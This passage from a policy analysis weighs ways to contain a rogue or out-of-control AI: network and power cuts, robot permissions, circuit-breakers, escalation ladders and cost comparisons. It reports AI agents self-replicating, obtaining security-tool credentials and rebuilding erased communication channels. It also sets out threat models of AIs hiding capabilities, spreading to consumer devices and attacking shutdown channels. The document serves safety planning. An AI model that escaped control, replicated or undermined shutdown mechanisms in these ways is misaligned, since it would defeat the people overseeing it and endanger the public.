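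Cutting a network keeps a system from copying itself to new machines, coordinating its copies and using outside services. The operator of a building can disconnect it within minutes, and an internet provider can cut off a customer. Copies that are already running keep running if their own machines have everything they need, as Palisade's did. In a minority of Palisade's successful runs, the agent downloaded the public weights from Hugging Face instead of copying them from the first machine. A company that hosts model files could stop these downloads from its site by withdrawing the files, although other people would still have copies.

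Cutting off a single building helps only if responders know the AI is running there. In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, a paper for RAND, Vermeer (2025) asks whether the United States could shut down the whole internet on its own at short notice. He defines loss of control more broadly than the Safety Report does, as AI systems operating outside human control in ways that developers or users did not intend. But he considers only extreme cases, in which a rogue AI threatens catastrophe and has spread around the world or is about to. Gruetzemacher was one of the paper's two peer reviewers, so his work and Vermeer's are not entirely independent.

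One approach is to disrupt routing, the system that determines where networks send data. The US government would need to control nearly all the largest backbone companies at once, and Vermeer thinks most of them are probably based abroad. Automatic monitoring elsewhere would probably detect the change and reverse it or filter it out. A capable AI might also set up its own routes through machines it controlled.

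Vermeer considers it more practical to shut down the root servers of the domain name system, which converts website names into numeric addresses. Twelve organisations run the root servers, nine headquartered in the United States and the others in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan. But many other servers keep copies of the records, and Vermeer estimates that most lookups would fail only after about a day. An AI that had stored the numeric addresses could do without the system, so this measure might hamper people more than the AI.

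The remaining approach is to disconnect the internet physically. The world has more than 1,000 exchange points, where networks connect, and more than 600 active or planned submarine cables. Data can also travel by satellite and over large companies' private links. Vermeer considers it impossible to disconnect the internet completely in time to be useful.

Even after a successful shutdown, the people removing the AI would have to coordinate their work without the internet.

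Partial disruption is more realistic. Vermeer thinks that disabling the 10 to 20 busiest exchange points, along with important groups of submarine cables, could disrupt a large majority of traffic and perhaps isolate some regions. The remaining traffic would have to use slower routes. Gruetzemacher agrees that partial disruption can be worthwhile, though he expects a rogue AI to keep spreading to some extent.

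Slowing a network would hinder the transfer of large models more than small ones. At 100 megabits per second, sending a 1 TB model takes about 22 hours. At 10 megabits per second, it takes more than nine days, but a 4 GB model takes less than an hour. A short text message arrives almost instantly at either speed. Partial disruption could therefore keep large models roughly where they are while responders look for them, but it would do little to stop existing copies from coordinating.

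### Autonomous robots and production

Autonomous robots would let an AI system act in the physical world, such as by repairing its own hardware or keeping people away from a power switch. Today's AI systems rely on people for such work, so disabling robots would do little to limit these systems. The company that runs a fleet of robots could send a stop command, and people nearby could use any off switch on the robot. A battery-powered robot would also stop eventually if it couldn't recharge.

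Responders would have to order their measures carefully, because cutting the network first could block a stop command. Gruetzemacher's proposal that robots should need a regularly renewed permission to operate avoids this problem. A robot that lost contact would stop when its permission expired, so with hourly renewals, cutting the network would stop the whole fleet within an hour. Gruetzemacher wants the robot's hardware or built-in low-level software to enforce the rule, so that an AI running on the robot could not override it. Robots built without such a mechanism would keep working after the network was cut.

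Gruetzemacher says little about production. The obvious factories to close are those that make chips, robots and spare parts, and their owners could halt most of them within hours or days. This would have little effect on the AI at first, because existing chips can work for years, but it would limit how far the AI could grow or repair itself during a long conflict. Gruetzemacher doesn't explain how closing factories would stop an incident already under way.

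### Power

Every computer and robot needs electricity, so cutting the supply can shut down even systems that responders can't locate. Grid operators can disconnect a district soon after deciding to, and a data center's operator can disconnect a single building. But many data centers have batteries and generators that can keep them running until the fuel runs out. Laptops can run for hours on their batteries, and solar panels with storage could power a few machines indefinitely. A power cut also doesn't erase stored weights. Gruetzemacher expects that a disabled system would probably start up again by default when the power returns.

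A widespread blackout would also endanger people who depend on medical equipment and pumped water, so the choice of area matters. Cutting power to a single data center could be a Class 0 measure, while a widespread blackout is Class 2.

Vermeer examines a far more violent way to attack the same infrastructure, the high-altitude electromagnetic pulse. A nuclear weapon detonated in space sends out a burst of energy that produces high voltages in wires on the ground and can disrupt or destroy electronics. This option is appealing because one country could act alone and affect a very large area within moments.

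The effect of an electromagnetic pulse on computers is hard to predict. A windowless building with metal siding weakens the pulse tenfold, and Vermeer suspects that large computing facilities are among the better-shielded buildings. Nobody can measure the damage under real conditions without setting off a pulse. It might do more harm to power lines than to the accelerators.

A strong pulse also covers only about 100,000 square kilometres. Vermeer estimates that covering the mainland United States would take 50 to 100 detonations, and covering a tenth of the world's land about 150. Other nuclear powers could easily mistake the attack for a first strike and retaliate. Even if they didn't, the attack would help only if it hurt the AI more than the people fighting it, who also need electricity and computers. An AI with shielded robots or good backups might recover before they did.

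Vermeer thinks it may be extremely unlikely that all these conditions would hold. If responders know which data centers they need to stop, cutting the power would be less destructive and less likely to start a war. Gruetzemacher mentions electromagnetic pulses and even nuclear weapons as possible ways to cause a Class 2 shutdown, but Vermeer's analysis gives strong reasons not to plan on them.

Vermeer also considers AI tools that would hunt a rogue AI, but he regards them as highly speculative. He concludes that no existing tool with global reach is likely to be reliable, and that governments would have to depend on fast local and national action agreed with other countries beforehand. He left out of his analysis local measures such as cutting power to data centers, so his pessimism about global shutdowns does not apply to them.

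### Shutdown systems as targets

Many of these measures would work faster if authorities could switch machines off remotely. But an AI system or a hostile government could attack the channel that carries the command. The attacker might disable the channel before anyone needed it, or use it to cause a blackout. This is a realistic concern, since OpenAI's agents obtained credentials for the company's security monitoring tool in July. A single channel that controlled thousands of data centers would be a far more valuable target than that tool.

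Gruetzemacher responds by making the decisive step physical, as in his proposed shutdown of power systems. Restarting those systems would require two people to authenticate themselves physically. He also wants automatic stops to fail safe, so that an attack on the mechanism causes disconnection rather than continued operation.

Expiring permissions work against an attacker that wants to keep machines running. They help less against one that wants to turn machines off, because it could do so by interfering with the permissions. That risk may be acceptable for warehouse robots but not for a national grid, which is a reason to use expiring permissions for robots and a manual switch for power, as Gruetzemacher does.

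*Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, is sceptical of safeguards like these. It responds to another RAND paper, which Gruetzemacher builds on. The post points out that human attackers have already defeated some of the proposed protections. For example, Stuxnet, malware that sabotaged Iranian nuclear equipment, reached computers not connected to the internet. The post adds that strengthening infrastructure could take years, which may be too long if AI advances quickly.

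Stuxnet shows that isolating a computer isn't enough, but not that software can close a switch only a person can reach. The weak point would be that person, whom an AI might deceive or persuade. The post is more hopeful here, agreeing with RAND that requiring several people to act together would lower an AI's chances, though it doubts they would become negligible.

### Systems beyond the authorities' reach

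Gruetzemacher himself also objects that Class 1 measures assume the AI depends on infrastructure that authorities can find and control, but a sophisticated system might have moved to consumer devices or other machines that nobody treats as critical. Somani and colleagues similarly warn that containment may fail if a system gains control of significant resources before anyone detects it.

One of Gruetzemacher's scenarios is a swarm of autonomous replicating agents spread over cloud services, home computers and other devices. Each agent would have only modest abilities, but responders would struggle to remove them all because they would be numerous and copy themselves readily. He distinguishes this from a highly capable rogue AI that is deeply embedded in infrastructure. Such an AI would prepare for attempts to contain it and might control money or physical assets.

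One reply is that no system is completely independent, because every copy runs on a computer that somebody owns and supplies with electricity. *Self-replicating seedbox servers using programmable money* (2026) describes server software that copies itself by renting commercial virtual servers and paying for them in Bitcoin. No human has to place the order, but the hosting company could still close the account. The company would first have to recognize the customer, and the system could move to another provider. Somani and colleagues recommend that governments track computing resources, which would make copies easier to find, at least on the large machines that the most capable models need.

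Tracking would help much less against small models on home computers. Authorities could disrupt the network around them, but this would cut off a whole population to reach a few machines, and the copies could keep running. No single country could deal with a widely distributed system alone. Gruetzemacher acknowledges that responders would need other governments' cooperation or have to violate their sovereignty, and he lists his failure to discuss this among the framework's most significant limitations.

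The other reply is to act before the system has spread. Gruetzemacher describes a short "self-exfiltration window", in which a capable system has escaped but hasn't built up spare copies and still depends on computers that responders can identify. Class 1 measures would be most likely to work then. In Palisade's tests each replication took 30 to 60 minutes, while Air and colleagues cite a median of 10 days for organisations to detect an intrusion. If every copy made one more each hour and none failed, a single system would become more than 1,000 in ten hours. The real rate would be much lower because vulnerable machines with suitable chips are scarce, but responders who needed ten days to notice could easily miss the window.

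## Automatic circuit-breakers for accidental loss of control

A person has to order the shutdown of a data center, network or power supply, which can take too long when people are losing control because automated systems are reacting to one another. If two trading agents respond to each other every 10 milliseconds, and each response is 10% larger than the last, the response after one second is nearly 14,000 times the size of the first. Automatically cutting the link after a fifth of a second would keep the growth below sevenfold. Real agents would run out of money long before the second was up, but still too soon for a person watching a screen to intervene.

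A loop like this ends once the link between the agents is broken, because neither is trying to keep it going. For such accidents, Gruetzemacher recommends circuit-breakers, which are automatic stops that engineers install beforehand. They trip at a set threshold and reset quickly. He expects little political resistance because markets, nuclear plants and power grids already use them.

### The parts of a circuit-breaker

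Designing a circuit-breaker means choosing a signal, a threshold, an action, a default state and a reset rule. For a company whose AI agents buy computing time, the signal might be purchases per minute and the threshold 500. The action could be to block new purchases while the agents continue other work. The default state is what happens if the counter itself breaks, and Gruetzemacher wants it to be disconnection. The reset rule might allow purchases again after 15 minutes, or only once an engineer has found the cause. He suggests that systems restart in a restricted safe mode.

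Gruetzemacher proposes breakers at three levels:

| Level | Proposed measures |
|---|---|
| Facility or organisation | Automatic kill switches; sandboxes; limits on how fast systems make decisions; points where a person must approve the next step |
| National | Legal authority to order AI shutdowns across sectors; networks that operators can quickly divide; emergency control of computing power |
| Global | Ways to shut systems down in several countries at once; agreed procedures for disconnecting infrastructure across borders |

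Most facility-level measures could work without waiting for a decision. The national and global ones mainly give officials powers that they must still choose to use. Without a signal and a threshold agreed in advance, these measures are emergency powers and would be about as slow as any other order. Gruetzemacher acknowledges that his distinction between circuit-breakers and escalation needs more work.

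### Stock and futures markets

US exchanges introduced market-wide trading halts in 1988, a year after the Dow Jones share index fell 22.6% in one day. They took more than two decades to settle on the present thresholds, according to the *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021), written by exchanges and trading firms. The first halt came in October 1997, after a fall of only 4.54%. Prices dropped again when trading resumed, and a second halt closed the market for the day. Staff at the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US securities markets, concluded that the thresholds were much too low. In 1998 the exchanges raised the first threshold to 10%, which was too high to halt trading during the "flash crash" of May 6, 2010, when the Dow fell about 9% in 13 minutes and then rebounded.

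Since 2012 the signal has been the S&P 500, an index of 500 large companies. Trading in shares and share options stops for 15 minutes if the index falls 7% from the previous day's close, and again if the fall reaches 13%, except in the last 35 minutes of the day. A fall of 20% ends trading for the day. The exchanges write these rules and the SEC approves them, though Gruetzemacher calls this an SEC rule.

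The 7% halt was triggered four times in March 2020 as the COVID-19 pandemic spread, including one second after the market opened on March 16. The MWCB Working Group found that more than 9,000 securities stopped trading promptly each day and that prices became less volatile after reopening. The index still went lower after every halt, reaching 12.18% below the previous close on March 16, but it never hit the 13% threshold.

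*New Research Finds Circuit Breakers Effective as Tools to Manage Volatility*, which summarizes a study by the World Federation of Exchanges, also reports that selling pressure eased after trading halts. Both studies come from the industry that runs the halts, and neither can show what would have happened without one.

The same days also show how much time a human step adds. CME, the Chicago futures exchange, halted trading in its share-index contracts by hand when staff heard the announcement on a conference call that was already open. This took about a minute, during which traders exchanged roughly 4,400 contracts.

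CME had its own automatic stop in 2010, and it tripped during the flash crash. The crash centred on the E-mini, a futures contract on the S&P 500. According to the official account quoted in *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2010), it began when an investment fund used a program to sell 75,000 contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. The program therefore sold faster when others traded more. Drum (2010) noted that the regulators blamed a firm trying to hedge its investments and found no market manipulation, which makes the crash a good model for an accidental incident.

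The contract fell 5.1% in 13 minutes, by which time less than 1% of the morning's buy orders remained. CME's system then paused trading for five seconds, during which traders could enter, change or cancel orders. IFM (2011), a financial education institute, explains that the system pauses trading when waiting sell orders would otherwise execute below a permitted price range and set off a series of further falls. Prices steadied when trading resumed and rose 6.4% over the next 23 minutes.

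CME Group (2010) credits the five-second pause with the recovery. CME has an interest in that conclusion, but Kirilenko and colleagues also recommend short pauses followed by a coordinated reopening. The timing supports CME's explanation, although prices might have recovered anyway. The pause may have worked because the fall came from a temporary shortage of buyers. FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash* reports that a committee advising the regulators thought five seconds could be too short after major news, when traders have real information to absorb.

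### Reactors and power grids

A nuclear reactor shuts down automatically, or scrams, when measurements such as power or coolant pressure leave their safe range. Control rods enter the core and absorb the neutrons that sustain the chain reaction. In many reactors, electromagnets hold the rods above the core, so the rods drop if the electricity fails. Gruetzemacher wants AI to have this kind of default state, in which a broken mechanism stops the process.

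But radioactive material in the core keeps producing heat after a scram. At Fukushima in 2011, the operating reactors shut down automatically after the earthquake. The tsunami then knocked out the power for their cooling systems, and three cores melted. An automatic stop on AI agents would have a similar limit, since it could not recall orders or payments the agents had already sent. Any equipment they had been running would still need someone to look after it.

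Power grids use automatic load shedding, which cuts off some customers to keep a power shortage from getting worse. The North American grid runs at 60 hertz (Hz), and the frequency falls when customers use more electricity than generators supply. If it falls too far, generators disconnect to avoid damage, which worsens the shortage. Load shedding usually starts between 59.5 and 59.3 Hz, according to the consultancy TRC's *NERC Recommends Approaches for Underfrequency Load Shedding Programs*.

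The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) sets the requirements. NERC's *PRC-006-2* defines the shortage as

imbalance = (load − generation) / load

and requires planners to design for imbalances of up to 25%. With demand of 100 gigawatts and a supply of 75, the scheme would have to shed about 25. In simulations, the frequency must settle between 59.3 and 60.7 Hz or stay above a specified curve for 60 seconds. Passing a simulation is weaker evidence than a record of real emergencies. SERC, a regional reliability body, has planners set the share of load to cut, the frequencies at which to cut it and the time delays. A delay can keep a brief dip from causing a blackout, but a long one gives a real shortage time to grow.

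### Knight Capital

On August 1, 2012, Knight Capital, a US share-trading firm, had no effective way to stop its malfunctioning software. A technician had failed to copy new code to one of eight servers, and orders sent to that server activated an old function that no longer stopped when it had bought or sold enough. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) records more than four million trades in about 45 minutes, from 212 customer orders. Knight lost over $460 million. It settled the case without admitting or denying the findings.

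Knight had most of the parts of a circuit-breaker. The unwanted shares went into an account with a $2 million limit, and a monitoring tool tracked its positions. But nothing connected the limit to the system that sent the orders. The tool raised no automatic alarm and didn't display the limits, so staff had to know them. By the end, Knight held about $6.65 billion in unwanted positions. At the average rate of accumulation, they would have passed the $2 million limit in about a second.

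Knight's internal system sent staff 97 emails about the fault before the market opened, but the company hadn't designed them as alerts and nobody acted on them. After the market opened, engineers tried to repair the software while it was still trading. They removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked correctly, and the same fault then appeared on those servers. Stopping trading before diagnosing the fault would have avoided this, but the SEC found that Knight had no procedure for when staff should disconnect a malfunctioning system.

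A former high-speed trader told Advanced Trading that even a minute or two would have been surprisingly slow. Markets Media reported a proposal for exchanges to cut off any broker whose trading volume passed a set threshold. This would work even if the failing company had no controls of its own. An AI provider or cloud company could similarly cut off a customer's agents when their activity passed a set threshold.

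### The cost of false alarms

A breaker that trips too easily also does damage. Consider 1,000 AI services, each with a monitor that checks it once an hour and has a 1 in 100,000 chance of tripping by mistake at each check. The expected number of false stops is:

1,000 services × 8,760 hours × 0.00001 = 87.6 a year

Across all 1,000 services, there would be a false stop about every four days, even though each operator might consider the monitor excellent because it would stop their service by mistake only once in about 11 years. The total loss would be only 22 hours of service a year if each stop lasted 15 minutes, but about 88 days if each required a day of investigation.

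Engineers could require a second signal to trip before the service stops. If the second signal has the same error rate and its errors have nothing to do with the first's, both trip falsely together at only 1 in 10 billion checks. But a faulty clock or a corrupted data feed could mislead both signals at once. What matters, then, is how often the second signal is also wrong when the first one is:

| Chance that the second signal is also wrong | False stops a year | Average time between them |
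|---|---|---|
| No second signal | 88 | 4 days |
| 1 in 100,000 (independent signals) | 0.0009 | About 1,100 years |
| 1 in 100 | 0.9 | 14 months |
| 1 in 10 | 9 | 6 weeks |

Two independent signals reduce false stops by a factor of 100,000. If only 1% of the first signal's errors also affect the second, the factor drops to about 100, which is still a large gain.

The stock exchanges face this problem too. The system that monitors the S&P 500 receives the index through three separate data feeds, which helps if one feed fails. But all three carry the same calculation, so an error in it would reach all of them. The MWCB Working Group therefore recommended that a separate organisation calculate the index independently.

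Requiring both signals also makes the breaker miss more real incidents. If each signal independently detects 95% of them, both will fire in only about 90%. A breaker that trips when any two of three such signals fire would catch about 99%, and independent errors would still cause a false stop only about once in 380 years.

Hourly checks would be far too slow for an accident like Knight's, which was over in 45 minutes. The exchanges update their index every second. If the 1,000 AI services were also checked every second, with the original error rate at each check, they would have more than 315,000 false stops a year. Faster monitoring needs a much lower error rate per check, or a rule that the signal must stay above the threshold for several seconds.

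Making disconnection the default means that a service also stops when its monitor breaks down. If each monitor did so once in ten years, the 1,000 services would have another 100 stops a year. That may be acceptable for agents that trade shares, but not for a service that helps to run a hospital unless staff can take over at once.

A single national breaker for all 1,000 services would trip by mistake only about once every 11 years, but it would stop everything at once. The average number of services stopped per year would be the same, but the damage could be much worse. This is why Gruetzemacher considers circuit-breakers generally unsuitable for Class 2, the widespread shutdown of critical infrastructure. He makes an exception for breakers with extreme thresholds, in case an incident leaves people unable to carry out containment themselves.

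### Moltbook and OpenClaw

Gruetzemacher mentions in a footnote an episode of unplanned coordination among AI agents, as an example of an accident that responders might neutralize easily. In January 2026, large numbers of agents began posting and replying to one another on Moltbook, a social network for personal AI agents such as those people run with the open-source software OpenClaw.

Moltbook fits that description in one respect, because the agents met on a single website that its operator could take offline. But it probably wasn't a loss of control in the Safety Report's sense. Owners could switch off their own agents, and Gruetzemacher gives no evidence that regaining control would have been costly. It's also unclear how much of the coordination was unplanned, because owners could tell their agents what to post.

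Choosing a signal to trip the breaker would also have been hard. Message volume is easy to measure, but the site existed for exchanging messages, so a breaker based on volume might have tripped simply because the site was popular. A better signal would be what agents did outside the site, such as many of them sending requests to the same company within a few minutes.

Removing one channel may not be enough. In OpenAI's July incident, agents pursuing a goal that required communication replaced their erased message board within days. Shutting down one site is more likely to work when agents are only reacting to what they read there.

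### Stops that set off other stops

Automatic stops can cause a cascade of their own. Suppose 300 of 1,000 AI services halt together and their work moves to the other 700, giving each 43% more to do. If the breakers on those 700 trip at 30% above normal load, they will stop too, even though nothing was wrong with them.

Something similar may have happened in the flash crash. The futures contract recovered after its five-second pause, but many individual shares kept falling. Within 20 minutes, traders made more than 20,000 trades at prices at least 60% away from where the shares had started. Euromoney's *FX comment* quotes the SEC's chairman as saying that differing rules across exchanges made the disruption worse. An early hypothesis was that the New York Stock Exchange had slowed trading in some shares while other exchanges carried on.

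People may also rush to act before a stop takes effect, which market specialists call the magnet effect. In 2016 an advisory group cited evidence from China that selling intensified as prices approached a 7% limit. The MWCB Working Group found no sign of this in March 2020, though it had only four halts to study. AI agents that knew their threshold could do the same, for example by placing all their orders just before they expected a halt.

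The right protection depends on whether the activity can be paused. Share trading can be, so the exchanges halt shares and options together, and selling cannot continue on another US exchange. Since October 2020, futures have resumed five minutes before shares, which gives traders a price to start from. In a proposal to the SEC, the New York Stock Exchange also committed to joining every industry-wide test of the halts and helping to analyse each real halt.

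Electricity supply must match demand at every moment, so when supply falls short, grid operators cut off part of the load to keep the rest running. NERC's *PRC-006-5* requires planners to identify "islands", parts of the grid that might separate from the rest, and to base their load-shedding plans on them. But a cut can worsen the shortage if it also disconnects local generators, such as rooftop solar panels. TRC reports that NERC now advises planners to account for these generators.

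AI services whose work can wait should queue new work when they stop, so that it doesn't move to other services. Those whose work can't wait should shut down in stages and have spare capacity or trained staff ready. These measures weaken the objection considerably, but they require operators to know which services depend on which. Grid planners can simulate these dependencies, but companies that rely on the same AI model may not know that they share it.

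### Dependence that grows over years

Some accidental losses of control, such as the growing dependence on AI that Gruetzemacher calls "slow capture", happen too slowly for circuit-breakers to help. In describing circuit-breakers, he assumes that events are moving too fast or that systems are too tightly connected, but slow capture involves no sudden change for a breaker to detect.

Even with a good measure of dependence, people would still have to decide what to do when it crossed a threshold. A circuit-breaker works by returning people to an arrangement that functions without the system, at least for a while. If a hospital's staff can no longer schedule surgery without AI, switching it off halts surgery. Before switching the AI off, the hospital would have to retrain its staff and practise scheduling by hand, which could take months or years.

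In the hardest case in Gruetzemacher's scheme, AI systems that run several kinds of infrastructure begin to reinforce one another's behaviour faster than people can follow. A breaker would have to act within seconds, and it would switch off systems that people no longer know how to replace.

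## Weighing the cost of containment against the threat

Engineers decide in advance when a circuit-breaker should trip, but when an AI system is working against the people trying to stop it, somebody has to decide during the incident how much damage to accept in order to contain it. If the alarm turns out to be false, isolating a server wastes an afternoon, while shutting down a national power grid would kill people.

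### The escalation ladder

For adversarial incidents, Gruetzemacher proposes an escalation ladder, a planned sequence of increasingly severe measures. Each step needs approval from a higher authority and stays in force until responders confirm that the threat is gone.

The idea of escalating in steps comes from nuclear strategy. In *On Escalation* (1965), the American strategist Herman Kahn described a ladder of 44 rungs leading from a diplomatic crisis to uncontrolled nuclear war. In *Arms and Influence* (1966), the economist Thomas Schelling analysed escalation as a kind of bargaining. By taking a limited step, a government signals that it is willing to run greater risks, and its opponent can still back down before the next one.

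Gruetzemacher keeps the ladder's structure but uses it mainly to keep the response proportionate and ensure that the right people approve each step. This changes how responders should escalate. A pause between steps, which gives the opponent time to reconsider in a nuclear crisis, may give an AI time to copy itself. Governments also ease pressure in return for concessions, but an AI that appears to cooperate may only be waiting for the network to come back. Gruetzemacher wants responders to keep every measure in place until they have verified that the threat is gone.

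The ladder follows the three classes of containment. Class 0 also includes using other AI systems against the rogue one, and Class 1 includes coordination with other countries. In Class 2, the highest, governments accept catastrophic damage to prevent existential damage. Gruetzemacher is inconsistent about where AI countermeasures belong, and elsewhere assigns to Class 1 the AI hunters that Vermeer considered. Class 1 seems right for any tool that would have to enter other people's computers.

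### Matching the response to the incident

Gruetzemacher sorts incidents with two matrices, one for adversarial incidents and one for accidental ones. One axis of both is entrenchment, meaning how deeply AI is embedded in infrastructure. The other axis is the AI's strategic capability in the adversarial matrix, and the speed and coupling of events in the accidental one. The response classes below are inferences from his descriptions of the scenarios.

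| Type | Capability or speed | Entrenchment | Scenario | Likely response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | Low | Low | "Nuisance rogue" that resists shutdown but is easy to contain | Class 0 |
| Adversarial | High | Low | Self-exfiltration window, just after a capable system escapes | Class 0 if it is still in one facility, otherwise Class 1 immediately |
| Adversarial | Low | High | Swarm of replicating agents | Class 1, probably for a long time |
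| Adversarial | High | High | Entrenched rogue AI | Class 1, with Class 2 as a last resort |
| Accidental | Low | Low | Weakened oversight with an easy way back | Class 0 |
| Accidental | High | Low | Cascade, like a flash crash among AI agents | Circuit-breakers in Class 0 or 1 |
| Accidental | Low | High | Slow capture through growing dependence | Rebuilding human skills; no emergency shutdown |
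| Accidental | High | High | AI systems reinforcing one another across infrastructure | Class 1 circuit-breakers; Class 2 only at extreme thresholds |

An entrenched AI is harder to contain because it is more likely to survive a shutdown and because the shutdown does more harm to people who depend on the same infrastructure. The accidental scenario in which control is easy to regain isn't a loss of control under the definition Gruetzemacher uses, so it is included mainly to complete the matrix.

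Responders may struggle to tell which scenario they are in. A capable AI that hid its abilities would look like a nuisance rogue, so responders would choose too weak a measure.

Decision-makers may not even know that an AI is responsible for a crisis. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a RAND exercise in which participants played members of the US National Security Council. A massive cyberattack had struck the United States, and the players first had to advise the president without knowing who was behind it. About a week later in the game, they learned that uncontrolled AI agents were spreading through the world's digital infrastructure. Players favoured incompatible responses depending on whether they suspected China, terrorists or a rogue AI. The exercise shows how people reason about such a crisis, but it doesn't show which response would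 work.

### What shutdowns have cost

On May 7, 2021, Colonial Pipeline closed its fuel pipeline from the US Gulf Coast to the East Coast after a ransomware attack. The company stopped operations to contain the attack, according to the U.S. Energy Information Administration's *Cyberattack halts fuel movement on Colonial petroleum pipeline* (2021). Colonial announced on May 13 that the whole system was running again, according to the Department of Energy's *Colonial Pipeline Cyber Incident*.

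Good Morning America reported that the pipeline carries about 45% of the fuel used on the East Coast. *Top U.S. fuel pipeline recovering from devastating ransomware attack* (Reuters, 2021) puts its capacity at 100 million gallons a day, so the six-day outage held back up to 600 million gallons. At $3 a gallon, roughly the pump price at the time, that fuel was worth $1.8 billion, although much of it was delayed rather than lost. Reuters also describes gasoline shortages, emergency declarations from Virginia to Florida, and production cuts at two refineries. Deliveries took several more days to recover.

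The power failure in Spain and Portugal on April 28, 2025 was an accident, but it indicates how disruptive a deliberate blackout might be. ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout*, from the association of European grid operators, attributes it to many interacting factors, including gaps in voltage control. Both countries lost their entire national load after a cascade of about 90 seconds, and restoration took 12 hours in Portugal and 16 in Spain, according to the trade publication Digital Substation.

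During the Iberian blackout, trains stopped, payment systems failed and network traffic fell by 83%. *Consequences of the Iberian Blackout Stretch across Europe*, from the Polish foreign-policy institute PISM, estimates that the blackout affected 60 million people and caused losses of between €0.4 billion and more than €2 billion. The European Conservative's *Spain’s Government Downplays Blackout’s True Economic Impact* quotes estimates for Spain of €400 million from CaixaBank Research and €1.6 billion, about 0.1% of the country's annual output, from the employers' confederation. Estimates of the cost differed by a factor of four or five even after the event.

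Some costs continue after power is restored. A year later, The Olive Press (2026), an English-language newspaper in Spain, reported an industry estimate of €1.8 billion for grid adjustment services in 2026. Some of that spending would have been necessary anyway, and the companies behind the estimate were pressing the regulator for more oversight.

National internet shutdowns are a closer comparison to cutting an AI's connections. Egypt's government shut down most internet access for five days during the protests of early 2011. The OECD estimated the direct cost at $90 million, or $18 million a day, excluding the effects on businesses outside telecommunications. In *The Economic Impact of Disruptions to Internet Connectivity*, a report for Facebook, Deloitte (2016) estimated that a highly connected country would lose $23.6 million a day for every 10 million inhabitants. At that rate, the United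 States, with about 340 million people, would lose roughly $800 million a day. The figure is probably too low now that more payments, deliveries and hospital systems depend on the internet.

None of these shutdowns lasted a full week, but containment has to last until neutralization is complete. Multiplying a daily cost by the number of days would understate the harm. Shops can sell what is on their shelves on the first day of a blackout, but after two weeks many people might have no food, clean water or medicine. Gruetzemacher expects that losing digital infrastructure across a region or more for even a few days could cause severe supply-chain shocks.

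### Waiting for damage to reach a threshold

Gruetzemacher suggests setting a damage threshold for each incident, of roughly the same order of magnitude as the damage that Class 1 or Class 2 measures would cause. The measures become warranted when the incident's damage to society passes that threshold. If cutting a network would cost $20 billion, responders would do it once the incident had caused something like $20 billion in damage.

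Waiting to use a containment measure until the damage equals the measure's cost has advantages. Damage is easier to observe than an AI's intentions, and the threshold discourages governments from blacking out a country over a minor incident. A textbook problem about skiing also gives the rule some mathematical support. Suppose a skier can rent skis for $50 a day or buy them for $500, but doesn't know how many days she will ski. If she rents until she has spent $500 and then buys, she never pays more than twice what she would have paid had she known the number of days in advance. Responders who follow the rule get a similar guarantee, provided that the measure stops the damage immediately and works as well late as early.

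A spreading AI breaks both conditions. Suppose total damage starts at $10 million and doubles every day, passing $20 billion after 11 days. If the network cut then takes three days to arrange, the damage will exceed $160 billion before the cut takes effect. If the AI started as a single copy and the number of copies also doubled every day, the cut will have to trap more than 16,000 copies.

Damage can also stay close to zero while the danger grows. During the self-exfiltration window, a careful AI might do nothing except copy itself. Containment would be most likely to work then, but responders using a threshold based on damage would wait.

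Colonial's decision shows the same problem on a smaller scale. The ransom was about $4.4 million, far less than the likely cost of closing the pipeline, so a strict damage threshold might have kept the pipeline open. The Center for Homeland Defense and Security's *2021 Colonial Pipeline Ransomware Attack* says the early shutdown helped protect the network that controls the pipeline. Nobody can know whether the attackers would have reached that network, but the chance that they would mattered more to the decision than the data they had already locked.

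Heavy past damage can also make containment seem more worthwhile than it is. If malware has caused $30 billion in losses but its source is gone and it has stopped spreading, cutting the network would add another $20 billion in losses without preventing further damage.

Gruetzemacher comes closer to a sound rule in his discussion of Class 2, where he requires the threat itself to be greater than the catastrophic harm that the shutdown would almost certainly cause. This focuses the decision on the harm that responders can still prevent.

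### Comparing expected costs

A better rule compares what each measure would cost from now on:

expected cost = C + p × q × L

C is the cost of the measure, including the harm it does to the public. p is the probability that the threat is real, q is the probability that the measure fails to contain a real threat, and L is the loss if the threat is not contained. The formula assumes that a successful measure prevents the whole loss and that a failed one prevents none of it. Damage already done matters only as evidence about p, q and L.

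In a hypothetical incident, an uncontained AI would cause $2 trillion in losses. Responders can isolate the suspect system, cut a network, shut down power, or do nothing. If they do nothing, the cost of containment, C, is zero, and the probability that the AI stays uncontained, q, is 1.

| Measure | C ($ billion) | q | Expected cost at p = 1% ($ billion) | At p = 20% | At p = 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
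| Nothing | 0 | 1 | 20 | 400 | 2,000 |
| Isolation | 0.05 | 0.4 | 8 | 160 | 800 |
| Network cut | 20 | 0.15 | 23 | 80 | 320 |
| Power shutdown | 600 | 0.05 | 601 | 620 | 700 |

At a probability of 20%, cutting the network is cheapest, even though the threat is probably a false alarm. Isolation becomes cheaper only when p falls below about 4%:

p = (20 − 0.05) / ((0.4 − 0.15) × 2,000) ≈ 0.04

Isolation is better than doing nothing whenever the chance of a real threat is above about 1 in 24,000, because it does so little harm compared with the threat. The same reasoning applies to much smaller incidents. Stopping OpenAI's test run on June 27 would have been much less disruptive than the break-in that followed.

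The power shutdown is never the best choice in this example, even when the threat is certain. It reduces the chance of failure by only 10 percentage points compared with the network cut, and costs $580 billion more. At p = 20%, the shutdown would be worth it only if the loss exceeded $29 trillion, about a quarter of the world's annual economic output. This supports Gruetzemacher's view that governments should reserve Class 2 for extreme threats.

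A more destructive measure also isn't necessarily more reliable. Vermeer told Vox that people "throw out these wild options as viable possibilities" when they imagine how to stop a rogue AI. In his analysis, electromagnetic pulses have an enormous C and a q that nobody can estimate well, so their destructiveness alone doesn't justify putting them at the top of the ladder.

The cost of a measure depends on how long it lasts. At Deloitte's rate, $20 billion would pay for about 25 days without internet in a country the size of the United States. If neutralization took longer and the network cut cost $60 billion, the cut would still be cheaper than isolation at p = 20%, but the break-even probability would rise from 4% to about 12%. Responders who expect a slow search for copies should therefore require stronger evidence before cutting the network.

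### When to wait for confirmation

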